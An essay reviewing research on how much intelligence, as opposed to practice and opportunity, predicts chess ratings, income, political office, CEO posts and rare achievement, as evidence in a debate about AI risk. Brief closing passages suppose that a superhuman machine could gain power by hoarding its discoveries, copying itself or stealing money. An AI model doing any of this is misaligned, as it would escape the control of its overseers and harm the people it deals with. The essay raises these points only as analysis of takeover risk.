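Most players who get good at chess have worked at it for thousands of hours. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, asked 104 players in Buenos Aires how many hours a week they had spent on chess, alone and with others, in each year of their lives. The players ranged from weak amateurs to three grandmasters. Old rating lists showed when 34 of them had reached 2200, the usual standard for a master.

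On average, those 34 needed 11,053 hours, but the fastest needed only 3,016 and the slowest 23,608, almost eight times as many. The relative gap was even wider for study alone, from 728 hours to 16,120. Some players had put in more than 25,000 hours in total without becoming masters.

In a 2011 review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, Campitelli and Gobet concluded that reaching master level takes at least about 3,000 hours of practice, and that practice is necessary but not sufficient. The second conclusion seems safe even if people misremember their hours. A player who has forgotten a few years of club evenings might be wrong by a factor of two, but probably not by a factor of eight.

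Gobet and Campitelli also fitted an equation to the ratings:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of practice with others) + 168 if the player ever had a coach

A coached player with 1,000 hours of such practice has a predicted rating of 946 + 729 + 168, or 1843. With 10,000 hours, the predicted rating is 2086. Each tenfold increase in practice adds 243 points, so the first thousand hours raise the rating far more than the next thousand. A player rated 243 points above an opponent would score about 80 per cent against them.

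The equation accounts for only about 36 per cent of the variance in ratings. For a player with 25,000 hours of practice and a coach, it predicts a rating of 2183, more than 600 points below Carlsen's. It may understate the value of practice, because people misremember their hours, which makes the measured slope too shallow. It is also based on players rated between 1490 and 2473, so it may not apply to Carlsen. Even so, the hours people report fall far short of explaining the full range of ratings.

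Carlsen's career also suggests that practice alone doesn't explain chess skill. He played his first tournament at eight and a half and became a grandmaster less than five years later. The average Argentine master needed 11,053 hours to reach a lower standard. To fit that many hours into the same period, Carlsen would have had to spend more than six hours on chess every day. *Psychological perspectives on expertise*, a survey of research, reports that Gobet and a colleague, Ereku, argued that the amount of practice can't account for his level.

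Starting age also matters. About one in four of Gobet and Campitelli's players who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 became an international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. Early starters have more years to practise, but their advantage remained after Gobet and Campitelli allowed for total hours of practice. Children may learn chess more easily than adults. Children who are already good at chess may also be more likely to get serious early.

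Most people who reach the top do not start very fast, however. In a 2025 review in *Science* of how leading scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players developed, Arne Güllich and colleagues found that the best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. The early performers had typically specialised early and practised their own discipline intensively, while the world-class adults had more often improved gradually and spent time on other disciplines. If that is right, we may learn less than we'd like about who ends up strongest from studies that measure skill in childhood.

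### Ericsson's definition of practice

Ericsson didn't think all hours of practice were equally useful. He made famous the phrase "deliberate practice", meaning structured training aimed at improving performance, as distinct from merely playing or working. How much of skill it explains depends partly on which activities are counted as deliberate practice.

*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. It defined practice as any structured activity designed to improve performance, with or without a teacher. On that definition, practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in performance at games, a category that included chess and Scrabble. This is a corrected figure, as the paper originally reported 26 per cent. Practice explained 21 per cent of the variance in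 music and less than 1 per cent in professional work.

The way researchers measured practice greatly affected the results. Across all fields, practice explained 20 per cent of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past, 12 per cent when they used questionnaires and only 5 per cent when somebody logged the practice at the time. Successful people may exaggerate how much they practised, but the gap could also arise because different fields favoured different methods.

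Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that Macnamara and colleagues had counted a lot of activity that wasn't deliberate practice. In Ericsson's original definition, a qualified teacher identifies what a particular student should improve and sets exercises for it. The student then works alone towards that goal, gets immediate feedback and tries again. Ericsson used the term purposeful practice for solitary study without a teacher, which he thought was useful but probably less effective.

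Ericsson and Harwell kept only the 14 studies that met their criteria. In these, deliberate and purposeful practice together explained 29 per cent of the variance in performance. The figure rose to 61 per cent when they corrected for people reporting their practice inaccurately, which weakens any correlation.

That last step depends heavily on how inaccurate the reports are. Reliability is how consistently a test or questionnaire gives the same answer, with 1 as perfect. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without errors. Ericsson and Harwell began with a correlation of 0.54 and assumed a reliability of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance. The corrected correlation is then 0.54 / √0.48, or 0.78, and squaring it means that practice explains 61 per cent of the variance in performance. If reports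 of practice have a reliability of 0.8 instead, the corrected correlation is 0.68 and practice explains about 46 per cent.

Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, point out that Ericsson himself had earlier put the reliability of such reports at 0.7 to 0.8. They also complain that he kept changing what he would accept as evidence. After their 2014 analysis he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had cited in favour of deliberate practice. In the 14 studies that he and Harwell kept, having a teacher made no clear difference. The correlation with performance was 0.56 for deliberate practice and 0.51 for the supposedly inferior kind of practice.

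Hambrick and colleagues combined six studies of chess and found an average correlation of 0.49 between practice and skill. After they corrected for unreliable measurement, practice explained 34 per cent of the variance in skill, which leaves about two thirds to other factors. The 34 per cent estimate is probably the most useful single figure in the dispute.

The differences in skill that measured practice doesn't explain come partly from intelligence, but also from starting age, the quality of coaching, motivation, personality and whatever the practice questionnaires failed to capture. *The impact of domain-specific experience on chess skill* (Burgoyne, Nye et al., 2019) reanalysed one of the main studies and found that players' current ratings correlated at 0.57 with how much they had studied in their peak period and at 0.56 with the number of chess books they owned. Owning books doesn't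 improve anyone's chess unless they read them, so both figures may partly measure how keen a player is.

Practice is clearly the better predictor of chess skill, but shares of variance exaggerate its lead over intelligence. The uncorrected correlations with skill are 0.49 for practice and 0.24 for intelligence, so practice explains about four times as much variance. However, being one standard deviation above average in practice predicts only about twice the rating advantage of being one standard deviation above average in intelligence.

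### Equal practice and unequal intelligence

A few studies measured both practice and intelligence in the same people. *Does Chess Need Intelligence?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2007) measured the IQ of 57 young players and recorded how much they practised and how long they had been playing. Practice had the most influence on skill. Intelligence still explained some of the differences in skill after the researchers allowed for practice, which is roughly what one would expect if cleverer children learned more from the same hours of practice.

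Among the 23 strongest children, however, those with higher IQs tended to be the weaker players. This group's correlation of −0.51 pulled down the average in the meta-analysis. Burgoyne and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.29 among the other children. Bilalić and colleagues attributed the reversal to practice, since the more intelligent children in the elite group had practised less.

Studying beginners also makes practice roughly equal, because none of them has had much. De Bruin and colleagues (2014) asked 21 children who were just learning chess to predict the best next move in a position from a game. Their scores correlated at 0.47 with IQ, about twice the average for all studies. But with so few children, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75. Finding a good move after a few lessons also requires much less skill than playing at a high level.

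Nemanja Vaci and colleagues came closest to the comparison we want in a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which followed tournament players through their careers instead of testing them once. More intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age.

If more intelligent players gain more from the same practice, their advantage should grow as everyone practises more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a player of average IQ gains 240 rating points from each tenfold increase in hours of practice, and one with an IQ of 115 gains 255. The second player is 15 points ahead after ten hours and 60 points ahead after 10,000. It then makes little sense to ask what fraction of either player's skill came from intelligence and what fraction from practice, because the two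 multiply, as a field's length and width do to give its area.

This seems to contradict the meta-analysis, in which intelligence mattered least among ranked adults, who have usually practised the most. Ericsson would say that their knowledge has replaced their reasoning. But the weak correlation may be due to how researchers find such players.

### What a correlation of 0.24 means in rating points

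Suppose chess ratings have a standard deviation of 250 points and correlate at 0.24 with IQ. A player whose IQ is one standard deviation higher than an opponent's will then, on average, be rated 60 points higher (0.24 × 250), which gives an expected score of about 0.59. This is only an illustration, because the correlation is an average from many kinds of test and the standard deviation is a round figure.

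If each standard deviation of IQ adds 60 rating points, the 2,000 points in Grace's argument would require 33 standard deviations, or about 500 IQ points. That is far more than the gap between any two people.

Players with IQs of 70 and 130 are four standard deviations apart, so their ratings would differ by 240 points on average, and the more intelligent player would score about 80 per cent in games between them. Gobet and Campitelli found almost the same advantage for players with ten times as much practice with others. A very large difference in intelligence would therefore be a substantial advantage, but a less intelligent player could make up for it with enough work.

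The estimate of 60 points falls to 55 if we use the corrected correlation of 0.22, and rises to 90 if we instead use the wider spread of ratings among online players, about 375 points. A bigger uncertainty is whether we can infer the effect of intelligence from correlations within groups of chess players at all.

### Who ends up in the studies

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. One possible reason, given in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, is that more able people are more likely to take up the game and excel at it. Researchers then often recruit from clubs and tournaments, where the weakest players seldom appear.

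Selecting people by chess skill can distort both the correlation and the slope, whereas selecting people with similar IQs, as the hypothetical sales firm did, weakens the correlation but needn't change the slope. Suppose again that the true slope is 60 points and the true correlation is 0.24. If a researcher recruits players by rating in a way that halves the spread of ratings, the correlation drops to 0.12 and the slope to about 16 points.

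People of average intelligence get into strong tournaments only if something else has made them good, such as unusually hard practice or a very early start. More intelligent players can get in without those advantages. The less intelligent players in these tournaments are therefore better than their IQs would suggest, which makes intelligence look less useful than it is.

This probably happened in the studies of ranked players. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 148, compared with the 200 that Elo assumed for his system. Their IQs were apparently less restricted. In the five studies that reported full-scale IQ, the mean was above average at 120.5, but the standard deviation was 14.8, almost the same as in the general population.

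A correlation of 0.14 and a spread of 148 rating points give a slope of about 21 points per standard deviation of IQ. If the ratings were bunched together only because the researchers selected players by chess skill, and the full spread was 200, the correlation would have been about 0.19 and the slope about 38 points. This rough correction nearly doubles the effect, but the effect is still small.

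Selection may also explain part of what Bilalić and colleagues found. If children can reach the elite group through either intelligence or hard work, those in it with lower IQs will tend to have worked harder. Selection on skill can therefore make intelligence and practice negatively related within the group even if they aren't in the population. In the simple model above, though, selection shrinks the effect of intelligence on skill but can't reverse it. The reversal would need another cause, such as chance, which can strongly affect results in a group of 23.

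Güllich and colleagues' finding about gradual starters has a similar weakness. Someone who was slow at 12 but world-class at 30 must have had other strengths, so we can't infer that starting slowly helps.

### Why able players may practise more

Intelligence may also improve chess skill by leading people to practise more. A child who improves quickly wins more games, enjoys them more and gets more encouragement from coaches. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Macnamara and colleagues quote, suggested in 1996 that deliberate practice may predict success because it is a stand-in for ability, since "we stop doing what we do not do well".

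If intelligence leads people to practise more, comparing players with equal practice removes part of its effect. Suppose an extra standard deviation of IQ adds 40 rating points directly and also leads people to practise 25 per cent more. On Gobet and Campitelli's equation, the extra practice adds 243 × log₁₀(1.25), or about 24 points. The full effect of intelligence is then about 64 points, but a researcher who holds practice fixed will find only 40.

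Both numbers are right. The 40 points measure how much more an able player gains from the same training, while the 64 points measure how far ahead that player is likely to end up. Grace's argument is about how people actually fare, so the larger figure is the relevant one. The critics' claim that practice explains the spread of ratings also weakens her argument less if intelligence partly explains how much people practice.

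More intelligent players don't always practice more, however. In Bilalić's elite group, the more intelligent children practiced less, perhaps because they had other things to do or could get by with fewer hours. Ignoring practice makes intelligence look less useful than it is in a group like this, and more useful than it is in a group where the more intelligent players practice more.

Twin studies suggest another reason not to treat practice as separate from natural ability. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and other twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so researchers can estimate genetic influence by checking whether identical twins are more alike than other twins. In 2014 Miriam Mosing and colleagues studied a large group of Swedish twins this way and found that the amount people practised music was substantially heritable. When one identical twin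 had practised more than the other, the one who practised more was no better at telling apart rhythms, melodies and pitches.

The twin study shows that a correlation between practice and skill may partly reflect genes that affect both. It doesn't show that practice is useless in music, let alone chess, because it tested hearing rather than playing an instrument, which nobody learns to do without practice.

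Ericsson and Harwell answer that the genetic effects found so far explain remarkably little of expert performance, apart from the effects of height and body size in sport. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a trait can be quite heritable even when researchers have found few of the genes involved. Twin studies estimate the combined influence of all genes without identifying any of them. But a heritable tendency to practise may come from traits other than intelligence, such as patience, competitiveness or a liking for sitting still, so the genetic share of practice can't simply be added to the effect of IQ.

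### A more generous estimate

Because of these problems, 60 points per standard deviation could be too low. The table repeats the illustration with other values, keeping the standard deviation of ratings at 250. The rows for 0.11 and 0.32 use the correlations for adults and young people, respectively. The last row assumes a true effect of 150 points, two and a half times the first estimate.

| Correlation | Points per standard deviation of IQ | Expected score with a lead of one standard deviation | Expected score, IQ 130 against IQ 70 | Standard deviations needed for 2,000 points |
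|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 28 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 73 |
| 0.24 | 60 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 33 |
| 0.32 | 80 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 13 |

A correlation of 0.60 is higher than nearly every result in the meta-analysis and well above what the rough correction for selection on rating gives. It is best seen as a deliberately generous allowance for everything that might make the effect of intelligence look smaller than it is.

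If IQ followed a perfect bell curve, the most and least intelligent of eight billion people would be nearly 13 standard deviations apart. If each standard deviation added 150 rating points, intelligence would put those two people about 1,900 points apart, which is almost the whole range of chess ratings. At 60 points per standard deviation, the gap would be about 760 points. Tournament players differ much less in intelligence than those two people, so most of the distance between a beginner and Carlsen must come from other things.

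But a player rated 760 points higher would still score about 99 per cent of the available points. So even on the lower estimate, a large enough lead in intelligence would decide nearly every game between players of typical skill for their IQs, although the usual differences in intelligence between people are too small to do this.

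## How strongly intelligence predicts income, office and achievement

Grace's best-known evidence from ordinary life is that people with an IQ of 130 earn an extra $6,000 to $18,500 a year. Her figure is accurate, but it measures only income, which is one kind of success.

### The source of Grace's figure

*Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) studied 7,403 Americans whom interviewers had followed since 1979 and who were mostly in their forties by 2004. According to Ohio State University's press release, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), each additional IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year. Over the 30 points between IQs of 100 and 130, that comes to $6,060 to $18,480. The paper itself puts the lower figure at $234 a point after allowing for other differences between people, so the range should start at about $7,000.

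The median American man working full time earned about $41,000 in 2004. A 30-point difference in IQ was therefore associated with an income difference of between 17 and 45 per cent of a typical man's pay. A 45 per cent raise is large, but it wouldn't give someone authority over other people.

Wealth matters more than income to Grace's argument, because money is one of the resources David could use to hold Charlotte back. Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. Scientific American reported that people with an IQ of 105 even had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of 110. Intelligence didn't reliably keep people out of financial trouble either. The share who had maxed out a credit card was 7.7 per cent at IQs of 75 and below, 12.1 per cent at 90 and 5.4 per cent at 115, then rose again at higher IQs.

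Marks (2022) used two American surveys, including the one Zagorsky had used, and reached a very different conclusion about wealth. Even among people with similar family backgrounds, education and occupations, an extra standard deviation of ability went with 43 per cent more wealth at around age 35 in the older group and 25 per cent more in the younger group. These percentages cover only people whose assets exceeded their debts.

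Part of the disagreement may come from the choice between dollars and percentages. A few very rich people can dominate a comparison of average dollars but have much less influence on a comparison of percentages. Zagorsky also compared people in similar circumstances, which intelligence may have helped to create. His press-release remark that intelligence "is not a factor for explaining wealth" looks too strong.

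### Education, occupation and income

Zagorsky studied one generation in one country. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) pooled many studies in which people took intelligence tests when young and were followed up years later. The average correlation with intelligence was 0.56 for education, a little over 0.4 for occupational status and 0.23 for income. Intelligence therefore shared about 31 per cent of its variance with education but only about 5 per cent with income.

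The correlation between intelligence and income depends a good deal on how old people are when researchers measure it. In *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams describes data from two American surveys in which general intelligence barely predicted earnings in people's late teens and early twenties. In one survey the relationship was briefly negative, presumably because many of the most intelligent people were still studying while others already had jobs. Intelligence then became steadily more important with age, so studies that stop when people are 25 will miss most of this increase.

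Strenze also calculated how well school grades and parents' social and economic status predicted success. Intelligence was a powerful predictor, but Strenze did not find it overwhelmingly better than either of these. This supports Grace's view that intelligence is one advantage among several, at least for people within the normal range.

### Members of parliament

Political office is a better test than income, since the argument for AI risk is about control. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where for decades the army gave nearly every young man a cognitive test. It covered verbal, spatial and technical reasoning, and the army converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched these scores with records of everyone who had run for municipal or national office since 1982.

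Swedish men who became mayors had scored an average of 0.68 standard deviations above the average man (an IQ of about 110), and members of parliament 0.84 (about 113). Men who ran for municipal office and lost scored closer to the general population. Mayors had the same average as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, while lawyers, academic social scientists and especially doctors scored higher. Swedish voters and parties evidently favour able people, but they don't generally choose the ablest.

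Grace describes the distribution of politicians' intelligence as "a slightly shifted curve", which fits these averages. But a modest shift can mean large differences in people's chances of entering parliament. Suppose that MPs' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as the population's, centred 0.84 standard deviations higher. A man's chance of becoming an MP would then be proportional to e^(0.84z), where z is the number of standard deviations he scores above the average. A man with an IQ of 130 (z = 2) would be about 5.4 times as likely to become an MP as a man of average IQ, and about 29 times as likely as a man with an IQ of 70.

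Almost no one with an IQ of 130 becomes an MP. Sweden may also be unusually good at choosing able politicians. Its parties draw up ranked lists of candidates and pay most of the campaign costs, so a candidate needs less money than in many other countries.

### Chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same army tests to study 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a company with assets of more than about $1.3 billion had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He had scored higher than 92 per cent of men on the army psychologists' rating of qualities such as persistence, initiative and emotional stability.

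He was also taller than 74 per cent of men. Adams and colleagues found that an extra centimetre of height contributed about as much to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive as 0.9 IQ points. Perhaps boards like tall men, or height goes with other traits they like, such as confidence.

Intelligence, personality and height explain only a small part of chief executives' high pay. The median large-company chief executive earned more than 99.9 per cent of the population. These men made about 12 times as much as men outside the high-paid professions that Adams and colleagues examined, and still nearly 10 times as much after allowing for the three traits. For each large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 male managers who had a better combination of the traits than the median large-company chief executive but didn't become one. Knüpfer and his co-authors suggest that many of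 the cleverest people don't want such a stressful job, Science Norway reports. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because these managers had already chosen a career in business.

Intelligence still affected a man's chances substantially. Men in the top quarter by cognitive score made up 69 per cent of the large-company chief executives, so they were nearly seven times as likely as other men to get such a job.

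### Whether ability levels off among the highest earners

The median chief executive's score suggests that beyond some point, earning more has little to do with being more intelligent. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found this pattern among 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

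Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected ability to level off somewhat at high pay, because if one early success brings a promotion, and the promotion brings contacts and further chances, small differences in luck or family background can grow into very large differences in pay. They found that ability also levelled off with occupational prestige, though less strongly. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to the cognitive ability of the people who held them.

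In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, the economist Marko Terviö (2023) tried to reproduce the Swedish result with Finnish army tests and earnings records. He found that the two countries' curves looked remarkably similar for the bottom nine tenths of earners. Within the top tenth, average ability levelled off in Sweden but rose more and more steeply in Finland, where 29 per cent of the top 1 per cent of earners had the highest possible score.

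Terviö then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to compare more than 350,000 men in Finland with a similar number in Norway. They found almost the same pattern in both countries, according to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation higher than median earners, and median earners scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 per cent. Hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners, though some high scorers earned very little.

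Nobody has explained why Sweden looks different. One possible reason is that the nine-point scale is too coarse to separate very able men from exceptional ones. About 15 per cent of the Swedish sample scored 8 or 9, according to the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023). But Terviö used a much finer scale for the Finnish men and got practically the same curve. He wonders whether some future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, or whether the two countries distinguish wages from business profits differently. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where the Swedish study's co-author Thijs Bol worked, cautions that the study's findings may not apply to women, other countries or other kinds of ability.

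In all three countries, top earners average around one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence, a level that about one person in six exceeds. Average intelligence levels off at the very top of the income range in Sweden but not in the other two countries, so the levelling looks more like a Swedish peculiarity than a general law. Even where the curve is steeper, most very intelligent people are not in the top 1 per cent of earners.

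A levelling off of ability among top earners also wouldn't show that extra intelligence had stopped being useful. Pay in some jobs rises for reasons unrelated to the people who do them. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that pay in finance had risen enormously over several decades with no sign that finance workers had become more talented. If workers from such an industry fill the top of the income distribution, the average ability of top earners may fall even though more intelligent people still do better work.

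### Achievement within the top 1 per cent

The strongest evidence against the view that intelligence gives only a modest advantage comes from people who scored very high on tests as children. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) began in 1971 and gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam for people about five years older. The SAT could distinguish among very able children, most of whom get nearly everything right on a normal school test. Researchers then followed the children for decades.

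Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1 per cent of ability, into four groups by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, these differences in ability still predicted who had accomplished unusual things. Lubinski and Benbow think other researchers saw no benefit from extra ability above a certain threshold because they used tests that were too easy, looked at ordinary outcomes or didn't wait long enough.

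The table compares SMPY participants in the top 1 per cent with two groups from the top one in 10,000. The figures for the top 1 per cent come from *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006). Those for the first of the two groups come from a 2013 study that Thompson (2016) quotes. The second group had entered a similar talent search at Duke University, and Makel and colleagues (2016) followed them to age 40.

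| Group | People | Doctorate | Tenure at a research university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPY, top 1 per cent | 1,975 | 28% of men, 24% of women | not given | not given |
| SMPY, top 1 in 10,000 | 320 | 44% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Duke, top 1 in 10,000 | 259 | 37% | 4.3% | 9% |

Barely 2 per cent of Americans have a PhD, according to the Fordham Institute, an education think tank. The comparison is rough, because a PhD is only one kind of doctorate, but the gap is very large, and much larger than the gap between the top 1 per cent and the top one in 10,000. The Duke group repeats the finding with different children, although its rates for patents and research posts were only about 60 per cent as high.

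Lubinski and colleagues also compared 380 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 on a test taken before the age of 13 with 586 graduate students from leading American programmes in maths, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful, including at getting the best academic posts. The early test thus identified future high achievers about as well as elite graduate schools did using years of grades and references.

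These children weren't a random sample of very able people, because somebody had encouraged them to enter a talent search. After they did well, their parents and teachers knew they were gifted and could give them harder work. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, found that what such people achieved also depended on their interests, how they wanted to live, and the balance between their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities.

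Older studies of the top 1 per cent show how much depends on opportunity. Lubinski and colleagues report that 27 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women in a group first studied in the 1920s earned doctorates. In a group from 1960, the figures were 30 and 5 per cent. Among the SMPY participants of the 1970s, the women's rate was 24 per cent. It rose because universities and employers had become more willing to accept women and attitudes to women's careers had changed, not because very able women had become more intelligent. This is strong evidence for Grace's claim that what an intelligent agent can do depends on what society allows.

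### Thresholds in the general population

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) used four long-running surveys covering 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to test the idea, popularised by Malcolm Gladwell and others, that an IQ above about 120 brings no further benefit. For most outcomes in education, work, health and social life, people with higher scores in youth did better later. The relationship was usually close to a straight line and otherwise practically absent, with almost no curve large enough to matter. Intelligence explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variance, depending on the outcome.

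Clearer Thinking ran its own test and likewise found that the effects of IQ differed only slightly between low-, average- and high-scoring groups, except on one measure of how good an employee someone was.

Surveys of the general population, however, include few people with extremely high IQs, so they provide little evidence about them. Of 48,558 people, we would expect about 1,100 to have an IQ above 130 but only about 66 to have one above 145. Brown and colleagues' result is good evidence that benefits don't stop at 120, but SMPY provides better evidence about the highest IQs.

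### Why average pay hides rare achievements

People at the top of Swedish politics and business average only about one standard deviation above everyone else in intelligence, yet the exceptionally able American children in SMPY were many times as likely as others to become professors or inventors. The findings are compatible because the Swedish studies measured the intelligence of people who had already succeeded, while SMPY tracked how often very able children went on to succeed.

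Even a modest correlation between IQ and success can greatly change the odds of outstanding achievement. Suppose that success correlates at 0.3 with IQ, that both follow bell curves, and that an achievement counts as outstanding only if one person in 10,000 manages it. IQ then explains just 9 per cent of the variance in success, and people with an IQ of 130 are on average only 0.6 standard deviations more successful than people with an IQ of 100. Yet they are 11 times as likely to reach the outstanding level, with about one in 1,860 doing so, compared with one in 20,700 at an IQ of 100.

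The average outstanding achiever in this model has an IQ of only about 118. Very intelligent people are much more likely to become outstanding achievers, but there are far more people of moderately high intelligence, so most achievers come from that group. Someone who looked only at the achievers would underestimate how much intelligence had helped them.

Terviö cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that about 7 per cent of Finnish men with the top score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those who scored below the median.

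Differences like this can have almost no effect on average earnings. Suppose one in 100 very able people, and one in 1,000 others, makes an invention that earns them $1 million. This tenfold difference would make the able group's average lifetime earnings $9,000 higher than the others' (0.009 × $1,000,000), or $225 a year over a 40-year career. That would be very hard to detect next to the thousands of dollars a year in Zagorsky's figures.

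Earnings also leave out the value that inventions create for other people. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. At that rate, an invention that earns its inventor $1 million is worth about $45 million in total. The same tenfold difference then amounts to about $400,000 of extra value per able person, nearly all of which goes to other people.

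Intelligence is therefore much more productive than Grace's figure suggests, but this doesn't make it much more powerful. An inventor who gives the world $44 million and keeps $1 million gains hardly any control over other people, which is roughly what happened to Trevithick. The small share that inventors keep may matter more to who ends up in charge than the total value they create. A machine that kept its discoveries to itself could gain much more power.

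### How much of the association is cause

Intelligent people differ from others in more than intelligence, so some of these associations would exist even if intelligence had no effect on them. Family background is the obvious other explanation, because well-off parents might give a child both higher test scores and a good start in a career.

Comparing siblings removes much of this influence, because they would have had the same parents, home and connections. Dal Bó and colleagues found that elected politicians had outscored their own brothers by 70 per cent as much as they had outscored the general population. Politicians' fathers, especially those of local councillors, also had incomes much like everybody else's. In the United States, Marks found that allowing for family background only slightly reduced the estimated effects of ability, whereas allowing for ability substantially reduced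 the effects of family background.

Schooling is harder to account for because it is partly a result of intelligence and partly a cause of test scores. The Institute for Family Studies' *Can Intelligence Predict Income?* splits the relationship between Americans' test scores and incomes into two nearly equal parts, one that works through education and one that doesn't. But participants took the test as teenagers and young adults, when some had already had more schooling than others.

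Falch and Sandgren (2008), in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, avoided this problem by using tests that Swedish children took at age ten, before they could make any choices about education. Most of the benefit for later earnings still came through education. If a clever child becomes a surgeon, her intelligence helped cause her income, but comparing her only with other surgeons would miss this. But some employers pay for the certificate itself, and a mind barred from medical school wouldn't get that part of the reward.

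Poor health can also lower both test scores and earnings. The army data don't fully account for this, since men with serious medical conditions often never serve. The Finnish records contain scores for about 80 per cent of men but only 69 per cent of the lowest-earning tenth, which makes it harder to say how intelligence and income are related among the lowest earners.

Personality probably accounts for more of the apparent effect of intelligence. In Finland, scores on a personality test rose with earnings in almost the same way as scores on the cognitive test, and scores on the two tests correlated at 0.41. If each correlates at 0.25 with income, then among men with the same personality score, an extra standard deviation of intelligence predicts only 0.18 standard deviations more income (0.25/1.41). Nearly a third of the apparent effect would be due to personality.

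Researchers still argue about whether intelligence or personality matters more. In 2022 Zisman and Ganzach wrote that others had greatly exaggerated the importance of personality compared with intelligence. They based this on an attempt to replicate an earlier paper by Golsteyn, Heckman, Humphries and a colleague. Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries replied that Zisman and Ganzach had emphasised one of the paper's findings and disregarded its main message.

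Together, the sibling comparisons and the tests at age ten make it very likely that intelligence itself helps people succeed. Its true effect on income is probably somewhat smaller than the raw association, and none of this evidence suggests that it is many times larger.

### Extrapolating to ten standard deviations

These results may not be a reliable guide to what a superhuman mind could do. If each standard deviation of intelligence added 15 per cent to income, a mind ten standard deviations above the average would earn 1.15^10, or about 4.05, times the average income. The 15 per cent is a reasonable round number, since Zagorsky's published range comes to about 9 to 23 per cent of a typical man's pay for every 15 IQ points. In 2004 such a mind would have earned around $166,000 a year, roughly a surgeon's salary, and a sceptic might conclude from this that we have nothing to fear from it.

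Predicted income at higher levels of intelligence depends almost entirely on how we extrapolate the relationship between the two. The four rules in the table give similar incomes at two standard deviations, near the limit of most of the data.

| Rule for each extra standard deviation | Income at 2 standard deviations | Income at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 15 per cent, but only up to 3 standard deviations | 1.32 times average | 1.5 times average |
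| Adds 15 per cent of the average income | 1.30 | 2.5 |
| Adds 15 per cent to the previous level | 1.32 | 4.05 |
| Adds 15 per cent, then 20, then 25, and so on | 1.38 | 23 |

Actual incomes vary so much that it would be hard to choose between these rules using data only from people with IQs below 130. The Finnish and Norwegian results are evidence for something steeper than a straight line, but only within the human range. IQ scores stop being meaningful far below ten standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 10²³ would reach on a bell curve.

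The prediction changes far more if we choose a different kind of success. Extrapolating from income suggests that a person ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would earn about as much as a well-paid surgeon. In the earlier model of outstanding achievement, where IQ explains only 9 per cent of the variance, the same person would have a 23 per cent chance of doing what one person in 10,000 does, more than 4,600 times the chance of someone with an IQ of 100.

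Income is an especially poor guide to what a machine could do. Human pay is limited because people can work only so many hours and employers can hire other applicants. A machine could run many copies of itself, keep its inventions secret or steal money instead of earning it. It might also do things that no human can do at any wage. A fourfold difference in pay is therefore no evidence that a superhuman mind would be weak.

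The extrapolation does not help the opposite side either. Even the prodigy in the achievement model fails 77 per cent of the time, and the model assumes that the human pattern continues far beyond any human. The data on pay and office do not show what happens when everyone else distrusts the clever agent and can refuse to deal with it. The case of women in the 1920s suggests that exclusion can hold back very able people for a long time, though these women were competing with men of similar ability rather than men far less intelligent than they were.

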